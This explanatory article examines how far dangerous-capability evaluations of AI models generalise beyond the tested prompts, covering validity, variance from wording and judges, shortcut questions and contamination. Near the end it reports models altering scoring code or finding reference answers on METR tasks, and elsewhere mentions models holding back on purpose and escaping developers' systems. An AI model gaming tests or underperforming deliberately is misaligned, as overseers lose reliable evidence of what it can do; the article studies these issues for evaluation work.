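# Generalisation of dangerous-capability evaluations beyond the specific prompts tested

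## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what is its result taken to show?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as building a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or driving AI research faster than people can oversee it. Most tested models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can write prose and code, answer questions and, with suitable software, operate a computer. Evaluators give a model a limited set of questions or tasks, score its responses, and draw a conclusion about what it can do in general. Companies and governments use that conclusion when deciding whether to release the model and with what protections. After release, people will make requests that no evaluator tried, so the test's usefulness depends on how far its result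 generalises to prompts (the exact texts given to the model), tasks and settings outside the test.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued for such tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, when very few existed. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and they listed nine capabilities that could contribute to it, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and a model's ability to escape its developer's systems and sustain itself elsewhere. OpenAI now uses a shorter list in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, grouping the capability tests under biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

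### Who runs the tests and what depends on them

Developers test their own models, and Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could replace this, because a company's researchers know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, also tests leading models before and after release, and private firms such as Irregular do similar work. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI judged the science too young for an independent test to certify a system as safe.

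Decisions still depend on the results. Shevlane and colleagues expected them to inform whether a company continues training a model, how it deploys the model, how strongly it protects the model against theft and what it discloses publicly. Three years later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on such tests. The usual mechanism is an if-then commitment, in which a developer names a level of capability in advance and promises particular safeguards if a model reaches it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating requires security controls and safeguards, and a Critical rating requires the company to halt further development until its safeguards and security meet a stricter standard.

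OpenAI first applied its upper rating, Critical, in 2026, to a model named GPT-6 Astra. In cybersecurity, the rating is for a model that can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or that can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a stated goal. After preliminary tests in August, the company could not rule that level out. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported a pause in August and a release in early September. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that by then the model had found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system kernel during expert-led testing, and had built working exploits. A browser and a kernel are a small sample of "many" critical systems,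 so even with good tests, the rating depends on an inference from that sample.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Evaluators distinguish what a model can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). On Harding and Sharadin's philosophical account, as summarised in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The condition matters because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A refusal may look like a failure in the scores, but it isn't evidence that the model doesn't know how to do the task. AISI therefore wants developers to supply a "helpful only" version of a model alongside the public one, and to let evaluators switch the safeguards off.

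The two properties also need different arithmetic. For capabilities, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, take over a standard model from psychological testing, in which the chance of getting an item (one question or task) right is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the ability of the test-taker, $b$ is the difficulty of the item, and $a$ sets how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. More ability never lowers that chance, but too much or too little of a propensity can. For example, one item used by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues offers a choice between ten dollars for certain, an even chance of thirty dollars, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of five hundred. The average payoffs are ten, fifteen and five dollars, so the middle option is best. A model that is too cautious takes the ten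 dollars, and a reckless one tries for the five hundred. The researchers therefore assign each such item a range of the propensity within which success is likely, and the chance of success falls on either side of that range.

A dangerous-capability evaluation deliberately leaves aside a model's propensity to cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Separate tests, which they called alignment evaluations, examine whether it would in fact behave badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) follows this division. Its alignment chapter includes a test of whether the model declines to exploit a honeypot, a piece of bait, during difficult hacking problems, while the capability assessments are in a separate chapter.

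### The main formats

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark uses them to test for hazardous knowledge. A harmless question in the same format would ask which part of a cell assembles proteins and offer four answers. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that a model earns the same point whether it reaches the right option by understanding the subject, eliminating the wrong options or guessing.

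Hacking competitions supplied the next format, the capture-the-flag puzzle. Organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a computer system, and the player must find and submit it. In one puzzle from the CSAW competition, the player must find a path through a maze inside a neural network. Gekker and colleagues, of the evaluation company Pattern Labs, mildly criticise this puzzle because evaluators have used the competition to measure hacking skill, while the maze requires general computer science with little connection to security.

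A long agent task tests whether a model can plan and act over many steps. Evaluators place the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, a working procedure and help in recovering from errors, and let it work on its own. The task may be harmless, such as fixing a faulty program or doing clerical work in a simulated office, or it may be an attack on a simulated company. For example, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concerns a simulated business network called Zero Energy, whose design had passed a security review and in which nobody had deliberately planted a way to break in.

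Some tests require human participants. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. The difference in their performance is the model's uplift. The tasks must be harmless in themselves but relevant to misuse. In other tests, the model tries to influence a person. For example, Google DeepMind's game "Make-me-say" is a harmless test of manipulation in which the model must get an unsuspecting human partner to say a particular word.

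Evaluators choose a test format largely by the time and resources it requires. AISI plans to begin with automated tests that take a few days, and to bring in experts and human trials, which can take several weeks, only if the automated tests reveal something concerning. The institute considers it an open scientific question how far automated results can substitute for results from experts and human trials.

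### Three steps from a score to a claim about harm

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) considers a model that correctly answers 60 per cent of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set. That figure describes only the model's performance on those questions as they were worded. Concluding that the model is dangerous, or that it is safe, requires three further steps.

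An evaluation's result is taken to apply to wordings other than those tested. Each item uses one particular prompt, and a user with the same purpose would phrase it differently. The difference can matter more than a human reader would expect. Gekker and colleagues warn that code style or a few lines of irrelevant information can change a model's success rate on a security task.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model that scores 60 per cent on some questions from a set will probably do about as well on the rest of that set. It is harder to decide which other tasks are similar enough for the same inference. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averages 100 per cent on simulated network attacks and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but 52 per cent on evasion. All three are hacking tasks, yet the two perfect scores would have been a poor guide to the third.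 AISI also found that performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, and it declines to infer weakness in one area from a low score in another.

Evaluators cannot release a pathogen or attack a power station to test a model, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes whether a model is capable from whether it is useful to a malicious person. A test can overstate the danger if the model gives a correct answer that the same person could have found online in a minute. A test can also understate the danger. Barnett and Thiergart point out that models may perform much better in real conditions than in a narrow test, because attackers can try approaches that evaluators never thought of.

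If anything bridges this last gap, it is a threat model, which describes who might cause which harm and how. Gekker and colleagues contrast security experts who use AI to build weapons that only states could build before with developers who have no security background and use AI to produce automated attack tools. A 5 per cent success rate on a set of hard tasks might be alarming in one case and unimportant in the other, and we can't tell which from the figure alone.

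In measurement theory, these steps fail when a test lacks construct validity or its result lacks external validity. A test has construct validity if it measures the capability it is named after, and its result has external validity if it holds outside the test conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists practical checks on construct validity, such as whether the test agrees with other measures of the same capability and whether it distinguishes that capability from related ones. The maze puzzle would do poorly on the second of these checks. Whether a problem concerns construct or external validity depends on the claim being made. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a cap on how much text an agent may process. The cap distorts the measurement if the claim is about what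 the model can do. If the claim is only about the model working under that cap, the measurement is sound, but it remains an open question whether anyone will use the model that way.

### One task, three possible capabilities

Gekker and colleagues give an example in which the two kinds of validity are in tension. The evaluation tests vulnerability research, the skill of discovering security weaknesses in software. The evaluators give a model code that contains a weakness. The model can reach hidden information by exploiting the weakness, and it passes when it submits that information.

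What a pass shows depends on facts outside the task itself. If the task was in the model's training data, the model may write out the solution from memory, and a pass doesn't show whether it can discover a weakness for itself. If the weakness is absent from the training data but described online, a model with internet access can look it up, so a pass shows that it can use other people's discoveries. Evaluators can improve construct validity by removing internet access, so that the model has to find the weakness itself, but this reduces external validity because real attackers are online.

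Using a weakness that nobody has described would avoid the dilemma, because the model could neither remember it nor look it up, but such weaknesses are hard to find. Zero Energy partly achieves this, because AISI planted no route into the network, so the model had to find its own.

### What a success and a failure establish

Success on an evaluation shows that the model has the capability, while failure shows only that this attempt did not find it. In Barnett and Thiergart's terms, evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound.

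A success shows that the model can do what it did under the conditions of the test, though the vulnerability example shows that this may be recall. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have held back on purpose, or may succeed later with a better prompt, a new tool or a little extra training. In September 2026 Irregular reported that the capabilities it observed in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In December AISI announced that the same model had solved Zero Energy. The targets differed, and AISI had switched the safeguards off, so the later result does not prove that Irregular measured badly. But it would have been risky to treat the September finding as an upper limit on what the model could do. Repeated failures do provide some evidence of inability, and statistics can quantify it, but only for further tasks of the same kind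 attempted in the same way.

Arguments for releasing a model rely mainly on its failure to show dangerous capabilities in testing. Barnett and Thiergart observe that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, often assume that a model that has not shown a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. They allow that this assumption could hold for deliberate misuse if evaluators were better than any attacker at eliciting a model's capabilities, but they think current evaluations fall well short of that. Several developers have in effect conceded that failure in testing is not enough to show safety. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 multiple companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

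## What does a score on some prompts say about prompts that were not tested?

Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model's score on some questions roughly predicts its score on others of the same kind. If so, statisticians can estimate how accurate the prediction is, provided they know what varies between tests. The questions vary, as do their wording and the person or program marking the answers. The model's answers to the same prompt may also vary, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Nearly all the measurements so far come from harmless benchmarks, which are fixed sets of items on subjects such as science, mathematics and general knowledge. The same methods apply to dangerous-capability evaluations, but the amount of variation may be different.

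### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. It distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of items in a test, and generalised accuracy is its performance on all the potential items similar to those. Decisions about dangerous capabilities nearly always depend on generalised accuracy, because real attackers will not give the model the evaluators' own questions.

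The share of correct answers is usually the best estimate of both benchmark accuracy (on the tested items) and generalised accuracy (on all items from the same source), but the uncertainty differs. Suppose a model takes a 200-item test many times and always gets the same 160 items right and the same 40 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is 80 per cent, with no uncertainty. Its generalised accuracy is uncertain because another 200 items from the same source would have included a few more, or a few fewer, that the model cannot do. The standard error, which is the typical size of the gap between an estimate and the truth, is therefore √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 0.028, for generalised accuracy. This gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 74.5 to 85.5 per cent.

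Real models are less consistent than this one. If $p_i$ is the model's chance of getting item $i$ right, and it attempts each of $N$ items $R$ times, the squared standard errors are

$$\text{benchmark: } \frac{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}{NR} \qquad\qquad \text{generalised: } \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{N} + \frac{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}{NR}$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the part the two formulas share "prediction noise" and the extra part "data noise". Repeated runs reduce prediction noise towards zero but don't reduce data noise, which falls only when evaluators add items.

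Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, shows wider intervals for generalised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond than for benchmark accuracy, as the formulas require. The textbook method, which divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items, gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy but a needlessly wide one for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues narrowed the generalised intervals with a mixed model, a statistical technique that estimates the models' abilities and the items' difficulties together. The added precision depends on further assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

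NIST also notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Suppose a second model always gets 154 of the 200 items right, against the first model's 160. The first model is three percentage points better on this test, and rerunning the test won't change that. How likely it is to be better on similar items depends on how many items the two disagree on. If the first model alone solves 16 items and the second alone solves 10, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points, and the lead could easily be due to the choice of test items. If the first model solves everything the second solves and six items more, the standard error falls to 1.2 points, and the lead probably holds. This is why *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* recommends comparing models item by item. Comparing only the totals would give a standard error of about 4 points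 in both cases.

### Splitting the variation into its sources

The choice of items is only one of the test conditions that could have been different. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational testing, accounts for several conditions at once. It estimates how far a score obtained under one set of conditions carries over to others that the researcher would have accepted just as readily. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains how to apply it to language models. Researchers first run a small study that varies every condition of interest, such as the wording and the number of runs, in all combinations. From the results, they estimate how much each condition contributes to the variance (the average squared distance of scores from their mean), and then use those estimates to predict how precise any other design would be. They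 must decide beforehand which wordings count as equivalent, because a rewording that adds a requirement to the task makes it a different test.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a full formula with terms for judges and for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. For one model at one temperature, marked against an answer key, it reduces to

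$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{wording}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{NVR}$$

for $N$ items, $V$ wordings and $R$ runs of each. The item component reflects the fact that some items are harder than others. The wording component captures wordings that raise or lower scores across the whole test. A wording may instead help on some items and hurt on others, and that goes into the item×wording component. Noise is whatever changes when the same prompt goes in twice. Only the wording term has no $N$ beneath it, so extra items cannot reduce it.

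In an invented example with one run of each prompt, the variance components are 0.15 for items, 0.004 for wording, 0.03 for item×wording and 0.05 for noise. They add up to 0.234, the variance of right-or-wrong answers from a model that scores about 63 per cent.

| Design | Item term | Wording term | Item×wording term | Noise term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 wording | 0.0015 | 0.0040 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.079 |
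| 400 items, 1 wording | 0.000375 | 0.0040 | 0.000075 | 0.000125 | 0.068 |
| 100 items, 4 wordings | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 0.000075 | 0.000125 | 0.052 |
| 400 items, 1 wording, wording term ignored | 0.000375 | – | 0.000075 | 0.000125 | 0.024 |

Quadrupling the items barely improves the estimate. Testing the original 100 items in four wordings each also takes 400 calls to the model, but improves the estimate much more. Even with unlimited items, a single wording would leave a standard error of 0.063. The bottom row shows what evaluators would report if they used one wording and treated it as the only one possible. They would put the model's accuracy between 58 and 68 per cent, when the evidence supports only a range of about 50 to 76 per cent.

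This false precision gets worse with more data. Messing showed this by having language models predict votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. With 2,000 comparisons, intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the true average only 78 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 95 per cent, because they had narrowed around the average for that one set-up.

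Many published intervals omit even more variation, because they include only differences between reruns of the same items. Messing reports that OpenAI calculated intervals this way for its GPT-5 system card and warned that they could be too narrow. A leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which sets agents 89 command-line tasks, uses the same method. Its intervals do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and of scaffold, which the formula treats as a kind of wording, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

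Repeating the same prompt is easy but often improves reliability only slightly. In Kishore's worked example, language models rate the politeness of short written requests. The data are simulated, so they illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence about real models. Five runs of one model with one prompt wording agree almost perfectly, at 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but reliability across other acceptable wordings and models is only 0.74. Averaging the five runs raises that to 0.78, while using four calls across two wordings and two models raises it to 0.88.

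Long agent tasks are a harder case because evaluators may have only a few dozen of them. With 30 items and the same invented components, the item term alone gives a standard error of 0.071, which rewording or rerunning the tasks would not reduce.

### How much does wording matter?

Published estimates of how much a score depends on the prompt range from almost nothing to most of the score. At the high end, Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as the capital letters, spaces and punctuation around the labels "Passage" and "Answer" (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, 2023). On one task, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by 76 percentage points. Writers still quote this figure, but it is an extreme result from a small 2023 model. Across 53 tasks and several models, the median gap between the best and worst of ten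 random formats was 7.5 percentage points.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of eight benchmarks without changing the correct answers. They added typing errors, split and merged words, padded prompts with quotation marks or blank lines, and had a language model paraphrase the questions. For most of the open-weight models (which anyone can download), these changes accounted for about half of the variance in whether an answer was right. For the commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, they accounted for over a quarter. A single type of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63 per cent of cases.

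Messing's figure for MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is 2.7 per cent. Romanou and colleagues attributed more than half of the variance on the same test to their changes. Both results can be right because they are shares of different quantities.

Romanou and colleagues divide up the variance of single answers. If a typing error makes a model fail one question and a blank line makes it pass another, both flips count in full, even though the total score stays the same. They also ran each prompt only once, so chance differences between runs count as effects of wording, and they therefore describe their figure as an upper bound. Messing divides up the variance of the average over 200 questions, four wordings and eight runs, in which most flips cancel out. The invented example can reproduce the disagreement. If the wording component is 0.00005 and the others stay as they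 were, wording and noise together make up 35 per cent of the variance of single answers, but the two wording terms make up 6 per cent of the variance of the average over 200 questions.

That smaller component is also more realistic for a well-run test of a recent model. Messing's four wordings produced scores between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent, which suggests a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, whereas a component of 0.004 implies more than six. With the smaller value, the advice from the worked example reverses, because 400 items in one wording give a standard error of 0.025 and 100 items in four wordings give 0.041. Messing likewise calculated that, for MMLU, it was better to add questions until the supply ran out and only then add wordings. An evaluator needs a pilot study on the test in question to know which case applies.

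The effect of rewording on scores also depends on the kind of rewording. Messing's variants were all clean instructions that asked for the answer in the same form. In *Brittlebench*, word-level damage such as typing errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by up to 6.5 points, while paraphrasing lowered it by up to 0.4. GPT-5, which Romanou and colleagues ran with minimal reasoning, lost up to 9.3 points from word-level damage and up to 5.7 from paraphrasing. Claude's result suggests that its score on the tested prompts is a better guide to untested prompts that are carefully written than to ones typed in a hurry.

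Marking is probably the largest source of exaggeration in the measured effect of wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in twelve wordings and marked the answers in two ways. In the traditional method, a program looks for an exact form of words or checks which option the model rates as most probable. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25 to 90 per cent depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the answers meant the right thing, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Sclar and colleagues marked mainly by the probability of the options, so some of their spread may have come from the marking.

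Messing found the same effect by accident. A fifth wording for MMLU left out the instruction to reply with a letter, so the models wrote long answers that were cut off at the length limit. Messing excluded that wording. Marking the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share due to wording from 2.7 to 70 per cent.

Wording still matters even with better marking. Hua and colleagues asked people to check a sample of answers, and the verdict was the same under all twelve wordings for 73 per cent of the questions, but for only 52 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. So the average can hold steady while the model's success on a particular question depends on how someone asks it. The steady average is what matters for a claim about overall ability, but it is weak evidence that a model cannot help with one specific dangerous step.

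### When another model marks the answers

Multiple-choice questions and capture-the-flag tasks can be scored with an answer key. Free-form answers need a judge, often another language model, and the choice of judge can affect the score far more than the wording does. Messing analysed 141 prompts and responses from AILuminate, a benchmark of whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. Differences in overall strictness among the three judges accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the average score. Including their disagreements over particular items and their reactions to different wordings brought the judges' share to 73 per cent. The wording of the instructions by itself contributed less than 0.5 per cent. About 94 per cent of responses were plainly safe, and the judges disagreed about the rest, which were borderline. AILuminate tests what models tend to do rather than what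 they can do, but experts' rubrics for biology answers could leave similar room for disagreement.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that a single judge limits a test in the same way as a single wording. Anand measured reliability as the share of variance that reflects real differences between the systems tested. With one judge, adding items raises reliability only towards a ceiling, because that judge's preference for particular systems never averages out. On the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, the ceiling was 0.80 for a panel of current judge models and 0.60 for a broader panel that included a weak one. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of giving marks, the ceiling rose to 0.986. Choosing between answers helps rank models, but it doesn't show whether either model has reached a dangerous level.

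### Average, consistent and best performance

The average over items and wordings, which has been the target so far, is the wrong target for some decisions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. On single tries, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on every repeated try, the average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent. When one success per family was enough, they scored 100 per cent.

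The gap is probably wider here than for easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues wanted failures that would look absurd and kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Even so, the same models look either perfect or noticeably unreliable depending on which of the three scores is used.

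A business that wants an agent to handle refunds unsupervised should look at the score for being right every time. Someone assessing danger should usually look at the best performance, because a person who wants to cause harm can reword a request, try again and keep whatever works. NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2, allows for this, noting that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior" (quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026).

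Retrying helps more when a model's failures vary from attempt to attempt than when it always fails the same tasks. Suppose two models each score 50 per cent on a set of hacking tasks. One always solves the same half and never the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task. With five tries at each task, the first would still solve 50 per cent and the second about 97 per cent. Real tests show milder versions of this contrast. NIST reports that models averaged about 83 per cent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. On the tables task, their results were more consistent on each question and varied more from question to question, so second attempts would help more with the fallacies. A single run of a test cannot reveal this difference. Researchers at Princeton University also note that plain accuracy does not distinguish an agent that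 fails on a fixed set of tasks from one that fails on different tasks each time.

Retrying is of limited use for causing harm. It works best when success is obvious, as when a program either breaks into a system or does not. A person without expertise gains much less from ten answers if they can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones. Long unattended tasks also require consistency that retrying doesn't provide, since one unnoticed mistake can ruin everything after it.

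Casual rewording seems to lower a model's score more than it raises it. Romanou and colleagues found that, averaged over kinds of change and six benchmarks, the worst variant lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 2.6 points and GPT-5's by 5.1, while the best variant raised each by less than half a point. An evaluator's clean prompt may therefore be close to the best that accidental variation can produce. But nobody designed those variants to help the model, and benchmark averages hide the questions on which a particular wording made the difference. An average and its standard error are also of little use for successes so rare that the test recorded none, which need a different calculation.

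### The population behind the sample

Every interval estimate of accuracy beyond the tested questions assumes that those questions were drawn from a larger population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) states this assumption openly and calls the population an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. If the tested questions are not roughly a random sample from the population that matters, the formulas still produce an interval, but it describes some other population.

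The assumption can fail when items resemble one another. Ten questions about the same passage give less information than ten unrelated ones, and Miller recommends a larger, "clustered" standard error for such groups. The overlap can also be less obvious. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed the scores of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found evidence that its items depend on one another beyond what the models' general ability would explain. With this kind of dependence, a 400-item test may give only as much information as a much smaller test of unrelated items.

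A score also depends on the mix of questions. Keller and colleagues found the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond especially hard for the 22 models, so the same models would have scored lower on a version with more chemistry. Evaluators can't easily correct for this by matching questions on apparent difficulty, because the difficulty assigned by the question-writers was only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. This may be because different things are hard for people and models, or because the writers misjudged.

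Nobody has a complete list of ways to misuse a model to sample from at random. Item-writers produce what they can think of, can mark and can safely publish. Messing compares the problem to coverage error in surveys, which arises when part of a population has no chance of being sampled. For example, a toxicity benchmark without coded hate speech yields precise but incomplete estimates. Similarly, results on 400 puzzles from hacking competitions can show with some precision how a model would do on another such puzzle. Whether they also show how it would do against a hospital's network depends on how much the puzzles have in common with that attack, which no term in the variance formula measures.

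## How can a model score well without having the capability?

A variance formula takes no account of how a model arrived at its correct answers. If a model can get items right without the capability, a large test may give a narrow confidence interval around a misleading score. Evaluators have found models picking the right option without seeing the question, reciting solutions from memory and tampering with the marking. They have also found items that test the wrong skill.

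### Right answers without the question

WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP benchmark, is a public set of 1,273 four-option questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Researchers often use it to check whether a safeguard works. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent.

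Suppose a harmless multiple-choice question about baking has the options "salt turns into gas", "flour boils", "yeast melts" and "yeast feeds on sugars and releases carbon dioxide, which the dough traps". The last is plainly the answer, even without seeing the question. A test-taker could choose it because it is the longest and most careful, or because the other three are false, though the second method does use some knowledge of baking.

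To find the questions with this weakness, O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models only the answer options. The models scored 55, 51 and 50 per cent. All three chose correctly on 405 questions (32 per cent of the test), while guessing would have produced about 20. O'Brien and colleagues classed these 405 as shortcut questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset.

They also made a cloze version, which leaves the answer options out of the prompt. A program measures the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, corrects for length, and takes the most probable answer as the model's choice. Each answer is scored separately, so the model can't compare them. This version has 1,076 questions because it excludes 197 that make no sense without the options, such as those with "both A and C" as an answer.

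O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model stays ignorant of a subject if its developers remove that subject from its training data. They trained several fairly small models from scratch. For the "strong filter", they removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. For the "weak filter", in the last stage of training, they kept any of these documents that a second program judged harmless.

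| Training data | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

On the cloze version, both filtered models fell to chance, while the unfiltered model stayed above it. So the same filtered model seems to have kept a fair amount of the knowledge, a little of it or none, depending on the version of the test. The cloze result isn't necessarily the right one, since a model may recognise an answer to which it would never have assigned a high probability by itself.

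The name "shortcut questions" is also slightly too strong. Filtering lowered scores on them by 17 to 24 points, at least about twice the drop on the robust questions. Choosing the longest answer requires no biology, so filtering should not have stopped models from using that trick. A model that knows biology can probably answer some of the 405 by ruling out the false options, in which case the robust subset excludes sound questions along with bad ones. Exposure to biological writing may also help a model pick up cues in the options. O'Brien and colleagues suspected this after training models on deliberately false biology documents often raised their scores.

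A shortcut breaks the link between the item and the capability, and more items of the same kind can't repair it. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and gets the rest right with probability $g$. Its expected score is

$$\text{score} = k + (1-k)\,g$$

The unfiltered model's score of 52.8 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of less than three percentage points either way. If the model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, $g$ is 0.25 and it knows about 37 per cent of the answers. If it instead picks the longest option, and this works as well on the questions it doesn't know as on the whole test, $g$ is 0.46 and it knows about 13 per cent. Ten thousand more questions in the same style would narrow the interval around 52.8 per cent but wouldn't help to choose between these two estimates.

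### Items the model has seen before

A model may also pick the right option because the question was in its training data. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, think this is the main reason models do well without seeing the question. They gave 17 open-weight models only the answer options from six harmless benchmarks. On MMLU, Qwen2-72B scored 48.8 per cent. Shuffling the options made almost no difference to the models' scores. But when Cao and colleagues replaced the wrong options with ones from other questions on the same subject, Qwen2-72B's score fell to 35.3 per cent, possibly because it had been recognising the original set of four options.

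The swap would also disturb cues such as relative length, so this experiment alone is inconclusive. A more direct experiment trained LLaMA-3-8B on questions from 15 subjects of a Chinese knowledge test. Its score from the answer options alone rose from 33 to 63 per cent on those subjects, but only from 32 to 34 per cent on 15 others. Contamination, the presence of test items in training data, can therefore raise scores even when the model doesn't see the questions. It is unlikely to fully explain the WMDP-Bio results, because Llama 3.3 had the highest score of the three models that saw only the options, and its reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023, three months before the benchmark's release.

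Contamination can be easier to spot in agent tasks. Gekker and colleagues recount a case that Talor Abramovich and colleagues found in a hacking puzzle from a public competition. The model had to extract the flag from a file it was given. It wrote a command to read the file and, in the same message, correctly wrote out what the command would return, though it had not yet interacted with the file. Abramovich and colleagues called this "soliloquizing". The model then submitted the flag and passed. The score looked like an ordinary success, and only the transcript, the record of everything the model wrote and did, showed that the answer came from memory.

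When a benchmark is contaminated, the model will keep getting the tested items right, but its score is not a reliable estimate of its accuracy on untested items, because it saw only the tested ones in training. New items would help, which is one reason some evaluators keep their test sets private.

### Solutions that nobody intended

Automatic marking checks for a result, which an agent may produce in a way the evaluators didn't foresee. Gekker and colleagues take an early example from Joel Lehman and colleagues' collection of anecdotes about digital evolution, a technique that improves programs through variation and selection. In a debugging task, a program had to produce output identical to the contents of a file. The evolved solution deleted the file and produced nothing, which earned it a nearly perfect score. Language models now exploit scoring in similar ways. METR, a research organisation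 that measures what AI agents can do, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models taking tests of software and AI research skills altered the scoring code or found the reference answer used to check their work. METR had designed those tasks to resist cheating.

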